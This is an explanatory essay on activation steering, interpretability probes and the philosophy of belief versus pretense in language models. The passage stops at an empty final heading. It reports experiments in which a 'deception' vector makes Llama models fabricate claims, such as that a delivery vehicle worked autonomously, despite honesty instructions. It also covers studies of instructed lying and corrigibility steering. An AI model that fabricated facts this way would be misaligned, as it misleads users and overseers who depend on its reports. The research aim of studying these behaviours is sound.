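# Does activation steering change what a language model believes, or only what it pretends?

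## How prompts and steering vectors act on a model

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the intermediate results of its computation. Prompting changes the output through text that the model reads, such as an instruction. Either technique can make a model assert something false, but it is much less clear whether either changes what the model believes.

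Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, produced the same kind of falsehood both ways in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. One of the prompts casts the model as the operator of a fleet of delivery vehicles and supplies a fact: a delivery logged as complete today needed remote manual help. A user then asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery autonomously. When prompts of this kind included an instruction to answer honestly, the replies scored close to 0 out of 100 for fabrication, on average over the scenarios. With an instruction to fabricate, they scored about 92. Luikham then went back to the honest instruction, left every word of it in place, and added a "deception" vector to the activations. The average rose to 78.3. Random vectors at the same strength left it below 1. (Another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, did the scoring.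 On a sample of 120 replies it agreed with a human 85 percent of the time about which ones were fabrications.)

When the model is instructed to say that the vehicle managed on its own, it presumably doesn't believe it, because the prompt contains both the fact and the order to misstate it. The steered reply is harder to interpret because nothing in the prompt asks for a falsehood. The vector may have made the model lie despite its instructions, or it may have changed what later stages of the computation treat as having happened, which would make the reply an unusual kind of honest mistake. The fabrication score would be the same in both cases. The model could also be doing something between belief and pretense called acceptance, which means adopting a premise for some purpose. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of what a prompt and a vector each do inside the network.

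### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of how the layers fit together. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream, computes a result, and adds it back in. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, and each contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Steering depends on this structure, because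 a vector that an experimenter adds to the stream becomes one more term in the sum that later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

So far each token has been on its own. The components that connect them are attention heads, of which every layer has several, and what they do is copy information from the stream of one token into the stream of another. For each token $j$ that it can see, a head computes a weight $a_j$ and extracts a vector $v_j$, and its output is the weighted average

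$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A prompt acts only through the model's ordinary computation. It adds tokens to the input, and these affect how the model processes later tokens to the extent that attention heads give them weight.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced such an instruction through a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. At about layer 10, attention heads at those tokens retrieved the subject of the question, and at layers 11 and 12 they retrieved the words telling the model to lie. The last position before the reply received the combined result at about layer 13. In the Australia example, intermediate layers at the formatting tokens already favored "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When the researchers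 blocked these connections, the model lied less successfully, and silencing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate. At least in this model, the network retrieves an instruction to lie at identifiable places and uses it.

Prompting includes giving instructions and in-context learning, where the prompt contains examples (such as a few statements already labeled TRUE or FALSE) and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they modify: fine-tuning modifies the weights through further training, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies activations. Removing the prompt text or the steering vector restores the original model, whereas fine-tuning leaves the model changed.

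### The difference-of-means recipe

The commonest way to make a steering vector is to collect two sets of texts that contrast in the property of interest, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract. With $P$ for the texts that have the property, $N$ for those that lack it, and $a(x)$ for the activation that text $x$ produces at the chosen layer and token position,

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x).$$

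To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative strength pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and a strength of zero leaves the model unsteered.

The averaging is meant to remove everything except the contrast. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the final letter, "A" or "B", so that topic and wording canceled in the subtraction. Luikham derived a deception vector from the last token of prompts that called for either honesty or fabrication.

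Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic, although real activations have hundreds or thousands. Suppose that true statements have an average activation of (3, 1) and false ones an average of (1, 1). The steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Now a sentence comes through with activation (1, 2), and the experimenter adds the vector at strength 1.5:

$$(1, 2) + 1.5 \times (2, 0) = (4, 2).$$

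The first number has moved a long way, but the second, which might relate to the sentence's subject matter, hasn't changed. At strength 1 the first number would have reached 3, the average for true statements, and at 1.5 it overshoots. In real models, overshooting can make the output worse. Luikham found that coherence fell at strengths above 1, and Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of strengths because larger ones degraded the text.

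The mean can also point in a direction that none of the individual differences share. If one pair of texts differs by (4, 2) and another by (0, −2), the average is again (2, 0), but neither pair's difference points that way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the method on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. On average, the vectors shifted answers in the intended direction, but they made the intended answer less likely for about a third of individual questions. These failures were most common where the individual differences pointed in many different directions.

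### Reading activations with a linear probe

Researchers can use the same geometry to read activations as well as change them. A linear probe is a simple classifier with a list of weights $w$ and a bias $b$, and its reading of an activation $h$ is $w \cdot h + b$. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples. A probe fit on statements labeled "true" or "false" is a truth probe, and a positive reading counts as "true".

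In the toy example, a probe with weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −2 gives the average true statement a score of +1 and the average false one a score of −1. Before steering, the sentence at (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as false. Steering moves it to (4, 2), where it scores 4 − 2 = +2. The logistic function converts these scores to a probability of "true" of about 27 percent before steering and 88 percent after.

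The probe's reading rose by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v) = 1.5 \times 2 = 3$, and it would have risen by 3 for any sentence, in any model, because the vector and the probe came from the same contrast. A probe applied at the point where the vector was added mostly checks the addition. Evidence of what the model does with the altered activation has to come from later layers or the output.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured how steering changes a model's true/false labels. They took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements about which country a city is in, including negated versions, and used it to steer the model on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Their scale runs from 0, where the vector has no effect, to 1, where the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, the vector scored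 0.85 for making the model label false statements TRUE and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit probes, scored 0.33 and 0.52 on the same data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that vectors of this type switched nearly every true/false label in LLaMA, Mistral and SmolLM models, with Qwen a partial exception.

Marks and Tegmark's results are a reason to be careful with the phrase "truth direction". As a control, they built a vector from text that was likely or unlikely but neither true nor false, and it scored 0.70 for turning false into true on the 13B model. This may be because the true sentences among the Spanish statements were also the probable ones. All their statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot separate truth from something like "commonly believed".

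### Where steering came from

Most of the methods above date from 2023, though researchers had already been shifting image generators along meaningful directions for years. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The model then produced a declaration of love.

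Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to classify answers as true or false from activations inside LLaMA 7B. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model in some sense "knew" more than its answers showed. They then shifted the activations of selected attention heads in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

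Panickssery and colleagues (usually cited in later papers as Rimsky and colleagues) then averaged over many pairs and compared the resulting vectors with prompting. One test measured corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people change it. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer a probability of 0.57 by default, 0.83 with the vector, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behavior, and 0.93 with both. Combining the two methods can therefore strengthen the effect, but it doesn't always, since the sycophancy vector had almost no effect in the same test.

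### Where prompts and vectors part ways

The words of a prompt have token positions, and attention heads can return to them at any later point. A model that reasons in writing can repeat an instruction, point out that it conflicts with other text, and decline to follow it. A steering vector has no position of its own because it is added to streams that already hold something, and the layers above receive only the total. In the worked example they receive (4, 2), just as they would if a sentence had produced (4, 2) without steering. The vector therefore adds no text that the model could object to. A strong vector may still produce totals unlike anything the model normally computes (whether any prompt could produce them is disputed), so a model might detect the interference in some other way.

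A vector also usually acts on every token. The one in the delivery experiment was applied to all tokens at fourteen successive layers. Prompts act more selectively, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) showed in *Steer Like the LLM*. They took replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under a prompt for sycophancy, ran the same replies through the model without that prompt, and calculated the difference in activations. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others.

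Researchers usually steer at every token, but this isn't always necessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short stretch starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes that token alone, and this often kept much of the effect across four models and five tasks. They also proved, for a single attention head but not a whole model, that changing one existing token can produce the same output as adding a prompt token would, if the head's weights meet a certain condition and the rest of the context is held fixed.

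Finally, a vector contains no sentence, whereas an instruction can say that the vehicle completed the delivery by itself. Luikham averaged the deception vector over many scenarios, leaving only what the fabricating prompts shared and the honest ones lacked. The model produced the specific falsehood about the delivery from the question and the facts it was given. Truth vectors similarly push any statement the model is processing toward TRUE, whether it is about Spanish vocabulary or cities. To get a model to take one specific claim as true, an experimenter also has to put the claim in the text or build the two contrasting sets around it.

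## Belief, acceptance and pretense, and how to tell them apart

Philosophers distinguish several ways of taking a claim as true, including belief, acceptance and pretense, mostly using human cases. Suppose a defense lawyer tells a jury that her client is innocent. If she is convinced of it, she believes the claim. If she thinks the evidence points to guilt but still chooses her witnesses and plans her questions as if he were innocent, because that is her job, she accepts it. An actor playing the lawyer on stage pretends. The speech could be the same in all three cases, so the words alone cannot settle which attitude the speaker has.

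### Belief and acceptance

In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston listed the tendencies of a person who believes a proposition *p*. She tends to say yes if asked whether *p*, and to feel that *p* is true when she considers the question. She also tends to believe what she thinks follows from *p*, to use *p* as a premise where it is relevant, to act in ways that would be appropriate if *p* were true, and to be surprised if she learns that it isn't. Other states can interfere with these tendencies, so someone keeping a secret may say no. She also can't choose her beliefs. Alston remarked that he would have no idea how to make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. Beliefs respond to evidence more or less automatically, and they don't change with the setting. Soter notes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that it would be very odd to believe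 on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, defined acceptance as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Someone who accepts *p* uses it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true to her. Belief, for Cohen, is the disposition to feel that *p* is true when one attends to the question. Belief is therefore passive and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Cohen also held that accepting a set of premises commits a person to whatever she can see follows from them, and that believing them does not.

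Alston thought this left too much out of belief, since using *p* as a premise is surely part of believing it. On his view the two attitudes share nearly all their dispositions, and acceptance mainly lacks the feeling that *p* is so and the involuntariness of belief. Researchers have no agreed way to check whether anything feels true to a language model, so a test has to rely on the other differences.

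His example of acceptance is a football captain arranging the defense before a play. Experience suggests that the opposing fullback will run into the middle of the line, so the captain accepts this and positions his players accordingly. He doesn't feel sure of it, because nobody can predict exactly what a quarterback will call. But he couldn't have accepted just any prediction, such as that the quarterback would run the ball the wrong way.

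Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, put more weight on the setting, arguing that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. To adapt one of his cases, someone planning a building project might take the highest cost estimates for granted because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend offered her a bet on the final cost, she would bet on a lower figure. Bratman insisted that acceptance is neither mere supposition nor mere pretense, and the planner is doing more than either because she commits real money based on the high estimates.

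Robert Stalnaker had earlier used "acceptance" more broadly. In *Inquiry* (1984), accepting a proposition means treating it as true for one reason or another and ignoring, for the moment, the possibility that it is false. Believing, presupposing and assuming for the sake of argument all count as acceptance. Showing that a model accepts a claim in this sense would not settle whether it believes the claim, so contrasting acceptance with belief requires Cohen and Bratman's narrower sense.

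Soter proposes that a person who accepts something she doesn't believe keeps her original belief but stops it from having its usual effects on reasoning and action. Soter calls this gating, and argues that people do it with the same mental processes they use to control an emotional reaction. If something similar happened in a language model, a researcher might find the model's original answer intact in its activations while the model reasoned from the opposite answer.

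### The banana and the telephone

Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), set out to explain how a child can treat a banana as a telephone without becoming confused about bananas. They pictured a person's beliefs as representations in a "Belief Box" and added a separate workspace, the "Possible World Box", for premises that the person may neither believe nor want to be true. (A box stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects. It isn't a place in the brain.)

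The game begins when the child puts the premise "this [the banana] is a telephone" into the workspace. The child's ordinary beliefs go in as well, including what people do with telephones. A mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the UpDater removes or changes any that contradict the premise. It also revises real beliefs when a person learns something new. The child then uses ordinary inference to work out what else would be true. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, two-year-olds pretended to fill two cups, and the experimenter turned one upside down. The children pointed to that one as the empty cup, though both had been empty throughout. An adult playing a cashier for Nichols and Stich took a pretend $20 for a pretend meal costing $4.85 and handed back $15.15, the correct change.

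Nichols and Stich suggested that pretended premises are in the same "code" as beliefs, so inference works the same way on both, but the rest of the mind uses them differently. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone never stores that premise as a belief, and so doesn't conclude that some bananas are telephones. Nichols and Stich called this cognitive quarantine. It isn't complete, because people remember what they pretended, and imagining something dangerous can produce real fear or something close to it.

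The theory also has to explain why anyone acts on a premise she doesn't believe. Nichols and Stich answered that the player has a true belief about what would happen if the premise held, and a real desire to behave in a similar, though not identical, way. For example, one participant who was pretending that there was a burglar in the basement picked up a telephone and dialed 911, but made sure the call didn't go through.

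Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), stressed the rules and props that players share. In one of his examples, children agree that tree stumps are bears. If a stump stands in a thicket where no child has looked, there is still a bear there in the game, and a child who denies it is mistaken about the game. This complicates any test of sincerity, because a player who keeps insisting that there is a bear may only be applying the rules correctly.

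### Five tests

The human cases suggest five questions to ask about any agent that asserts a doubtful claim.

One way to tell these attitudes apart is to check whether they hold across contexts. In Soter's example, the unconvinced lawyer relies on her client's innocence in court but not at brunch with friends. A convinced lawyer would rely on it in both places. The actor stops pretending on leaving the stage.

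Belief, acceptance and pretense differ in whether an agent can adopt them on request. A request is not evidence, so it can't by itself bring about a belief. It can bring about acceptance, within the limits that Alston's captain illustrates. It can also bring about much more far-fetched pretense, as when Nichols and Stich asked students to pretend to be dead cats. People may still refuse. In one recorded play session, a four-year-old declined to pretend that a monster was coming because it was too scary.

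Another test is whether the claim guides unrelated reasoning. Suppose the lawyer's sister asks whether the client would make a safe babysitter. Only a lawyer who believes the client is innocent would rely on that innocence to answer her. People also draw many inferences from claims they merely accept or pretend are true, but only within the context of that acceptance or pretense.

Belief, acceptance and pretense end under different conditions. People give up a belief, or should, when the evidence goes against it. A lawyer who accepts a premise for a case no longer needs it after the verdict, whatever the evidence, and a pretense lasts only until the players stop pretending.

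One test is whether the agent still tracks the real facts. The participant who dialed 911 plainly did, since she took precautions. Someone with a false belief has no separate, accurate record of those facts.

| Test | Belief | Acceptance | Pretense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold across contexts? | Yes, wherever the claim is relevant | Only where the purpose applies | Only inside the game |
| Can the agent adopt it on request? | No, it takes evidence | Yes, within limits | Yes, even if the claim is absurd |
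| Does it guide unrelated reasoning? | Yes | No, but it guides real decisions that serve the purpose | No, but it guides inference and play inside the game |
| What ends it? | Evidence against the claim | The end of the task, or a change in practical reasons | The end of the game |
| Does the agent still track the real facts? | Not separately: the claim is what the agent takes the facts to be | Usually | Yes |

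No single row of the table is decisive. Some philosophers think human belief is fragmented, so a person can draw on a belief in one setting but not in another without choosing to. Beliefs can also resist evidence. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment in which heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe a report about caffeine's harmful effects. Acceptance and pretense are hard to separate on most rows, and they differ most clearly when an action has consequences. The football captain actually moves his players, whereas the participant with the telephone made sure that no police would come.

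The tests need some adjustment for a steered model. The question about requests applies to prompts but is little help with steering vectors, because a vector is neither a request nor evidence. A vector might still produce a belief, just as a brain injury might leave someone with a false one. Removing the vector ends the effect, but this is not like changing one's mind or ending a game. A more informative test is whether contrary evidence changes the model's answer while the vector is still on. The belief-depth tests that researchers now run on models combine several such questions.

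### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Before asking whether steering changes a model's beliefs, it would help to know whether models have any. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts under a rule that rewards honesty. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that these methods don't work for language models, which can't receive payment and may not care about money. But researchers have complete access to a model's internal computation, which they don't have with people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for an internal representation of truth that the model uses to tag sentences as true or false, and then uses in working out what to write. They give four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

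*Accuracy.* Readings of the representation, from a truth probe for example, should mostly be right on questions whose answers the model should have learned, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since a model trained on falsehoods could reason well and still be wrong. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

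*Coherence.* The readings should be logically consistent, should survive rephrasing and should extend to combinations of sentences. If $P(A)$ is the probability of truth that a probe assigns to a sentence $A$, then coherence requires among other things that

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

A probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should assign 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". If it assigns 0.6 to the second sentence, it may be responding to the word "Paris" or to the sentence's structure. Researchers can check for this consistency without knowing which statement is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probe's probabilities for the two should still add up to 1.

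*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method should work for cities, numbers and people's characters. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way nobody can read. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's work, where the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

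*Use.* The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. An experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward representing the claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The test is generally harder to apply, because how an agent acts on a belief depends on its aims, and a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does but uses them to deceive.

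Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, then steered along the directions the probes found. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which satisfies accuracy, and steering reliably changed the models' later behavior, which satisfies use. When the training data were diverse, the probes found truth directions that agreed across subject areas, which satisfies uniformity. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, and found it only moderate in all the models. Single heads gave particularly encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes like belief on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role.

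The uniformity result is perhaps the easiest to overinterpret. Training a probe on a mixture of subjects finds whatever direction works for all of them, so the probe's success shows that such a direction exists, not that the model itself uses one direction for every subject. Moderate coherence is also a real shortfall, though people aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence in models. It treats the departures as something to measure, and distinguishes how strongly a model holds one belief from how stable that belief is within a wider system.

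But even a model that fully met all four criteria might not believe what a steering vector makes it assert. The criteria identify a representation that can carry beliefs, but they don't separate belief from acceptance or pretense, because a premise that someone merely accepts also affects her conclusions coherently. If Nichols and Stich are right that pretended premises share a code with beliefs, and a model is arranged similarly, a vector could change the model's answers by writing to either box. Firmness under challenge isn't among the criteria either, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should stay stable over a conversation.

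Some evidence suggests that models work this way when they process text about other people's beliefs. Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models separate what a text says someone believes from what it says is true. They found that models represent a value such as "blue" in the same format in both cases. When they took the part of the activations that carried the value for belief and put it into questions about reality, or the reverse, the answer moved 87 to 95 percent of the way toward the transplanted value in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. A separate "router" selected which value to use for a question, and it hardly transferred. The parallel is only suggestive, because these are beliefs that a text attributes to someone, not the model's own pretenses. Still, a probe that read the shared format and missed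 the router could not show whether the model was applying a claim to the real world.

### Doubts about reading beliefs off a model

Herrmann and Levinstein developed their criteria after finding flaws in earlier probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they tested probes that had scored well on data containing simple statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", but no negations. On a set of common facts, adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even for probes trained on some negated sentences.

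More varied data, such as Marks and Tegmark's, can fix that fault. A deeper problem is that researchers can only train and check probes on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. A probe for one of these properties would get the same score as a probe for truth. Requiring coherence doesn't help much, because these rival properties are roughly coherent too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem in its own truth probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

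Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take roughly this approach. They infer one hidden quantity from a model's outputs and interpret it as a degree of belief. In highly capable models, this quantity predicts responses to new prompts, and across models the predictions tend to improve with capability. This is good evidence that it is useful to describe models as having beliefs, though a consistent pretense might be just as predictable on the prompts an experimenter tries. Researchers also can't simply rely on what a model says drives its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had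 models choose between two options described by graded attributes. The choices were predictable, but the attribute that a model named as most important only partly matched what was driving them.

A more radical doubt is that models can't have beliefs at all, because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, so whether models do it is an empirical question.

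Simon Goldstein and Levinstein address the sceptics in more detail in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), asking whether models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about whether an inner state represents something because it carries information about it, is caused by it, shares its structure, or has the function of representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations because they meet key conditions of all these theories. They also argue that the usual objections fail, including that models lack senses and that they merely repeat what they have memorized. They find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive, which matters here because most accounts would not count a state as a belief if it represents a claim but doesn't steadily guide action.

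Whether someone believes something may also not always have a yes-or-no answer. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares believing something to being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person matches a stereotype, by snapping at small provocations and cooling down slowly, and there is no further fact about the temper behind these dispositions. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is likewise a matter of having enough of the right dispositions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he applies this to a person who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions suggest otherwise. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it.

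A steered model could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it insists that the delivery vehicle needed no help, defends this claim when a user objects, and then schedules a technician to find out why the vehicle needed help. On Schwitzgebel's account, an accurate description of those dispositions is complete, and no better probe would find a hidden belief that settles whether the model believes the vehicle needed no help.

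## The view that steering changes belief

The best-developed argument that steering changes belief comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner starts with some confidence in a hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives. Several researchers had already described in-context learning this way. They proposed that a model learns latent concepts during training, and that a prompt provides evidence about which of them apply. These concepts are hidden features of whatever produces a text, such as its topic or the character of its speaker. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extended this account to steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They argue that a steering vector changes how probable the model considers a concept before it has seen any examples. If they are right, prompts and vectors both change the model's confidence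 in the concept, and a single formula should predict their combined effect.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let $c$ be a concept, for example that the speaker is ruthless, and let $c'$ be its opposite. After the model reads a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds on $c$ as

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the prompt. The second compares how probable the prompt would be from a ruthless speaker with how probable it would be from anyone else. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the prior and the evidence each add their own term to the log odds. Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half. In general, log odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of

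$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}},$$

which is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Its curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Now suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, all of which fit $c$ and not $c'$. For an ideal learner, each would add the same amount to the log odds. Language models get less out of each further example, and earlier studies had found that the decline follows a power law. If the $n$th example adds $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

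$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ stands for $A/(1-\alpha)$. Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount. Bigelow and colleagues included it because models behave that way.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations and that directions for different concepts barely overlap. The log odds of $c$ are then a linear function of the activation, $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $m$ changes them by $m\,(w \cdot v)$, or $a \cdot m$ for short. (The strength is $m$ here because $\alpha$ stands for the exponent.) Steering raises a truth probe's reading by the same arithmetic. The steering term requires the further assumption that the model's later layers use this quantity to produce an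 answer.

The shift $a \cdot m$ is the same whatever the prompt contains. In Bayes' rule the prior is the term that doesn't depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior. With $b$ for the prior log odds of the unsteered model, the complete formula is

$$\text{log odds of } c = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept draws level with its opposite:

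$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a \cdot m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log odds of the behavior with no steering and no examples are −4, a probability of about 2 percent. Adding $N$ examples raises the log odds by half the square root of $N$, so each example helps less than the one before. Without steering, it takes 64 examples to reach even odds. At a steering strength of 1, the vector adds 2 and the examples only have to add the other 2, which takes 16 of them. At a strength of 2, the odds are even with no examples. Steering in the opposite direction, at −1, raises the number of examples needed to 144.

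| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 144 | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

The effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log odds but not in probability. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the log odds. This raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and by 38 points with 64, because the same change in log odds moves the probability most when it is near one half. Near that point, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can therefore change a model's behavior abruptly.

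### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on personality questionnaires that a language model had written for an earlier project. They chose five personas that chat models normally avoid, three with antisocial traits and two with a nihilistic outlook. Each questionnaire has 1,000 items that ask whether a given statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer yes to half of them and no to the other half, so a vector that only made the model say yes more often would not have improved the match with the persona's answers. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, then a new question.

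The researchers built vectors with the difference-of-means method and added them at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the probability of the persona's answer at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random prompts for each combination. For each persona, they fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the resulting 725 averages. To check the fit, they held out a few neighboring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the held-out results, until they had covered every strength. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

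The correlations were similar in two other models. They were 0.98 overall and 0.91 for the crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted a persona after only a few examples, but the formula still fitted at 0.98. It fitted less closely, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science. Another task, which had no persona, was to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers swapped the three labels by a fixed rule, and the vector pointed from the normal labeling to the swapped one. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, and the correlation was 0.96.

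These are good predictions from four numbers, though the test was easy in some respects. The researchers fitted the numbers separately for each model and persona, and most of the steering strengths they held out for testing lay between strengths they had used for fitting. The formula was therefore mostly interpolating between known results, and it couldn't have predicted how a new vector would perform. It also describes averages over many prompts, not the answer to a particular question.

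The formula fails at high steering strengths. The probability of the persona's answer drifted back to one half, even in prompts full of examples, when it should have approached certainty if steering kept raising the prior. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models represent belief linearly only within some region of their activations and that strong vectors push the activations outside it. Some critics hold that even moderate steering produces states that no prompt could. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. These models may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or the method for building the vector may have produced a poor one.

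A steering vector that changes a model's expectation about one thing can also disturb another that the experimenter meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B read a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next one matched the distribution's average and spread. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from the position for an average of 300 toward the one for 700, the predicted average rose as intended, but halfway there the predicted spread had become much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances between activations match distances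 between the behaviors they produce, and argues that steering should follow this geometry.

### Stories and competing answers

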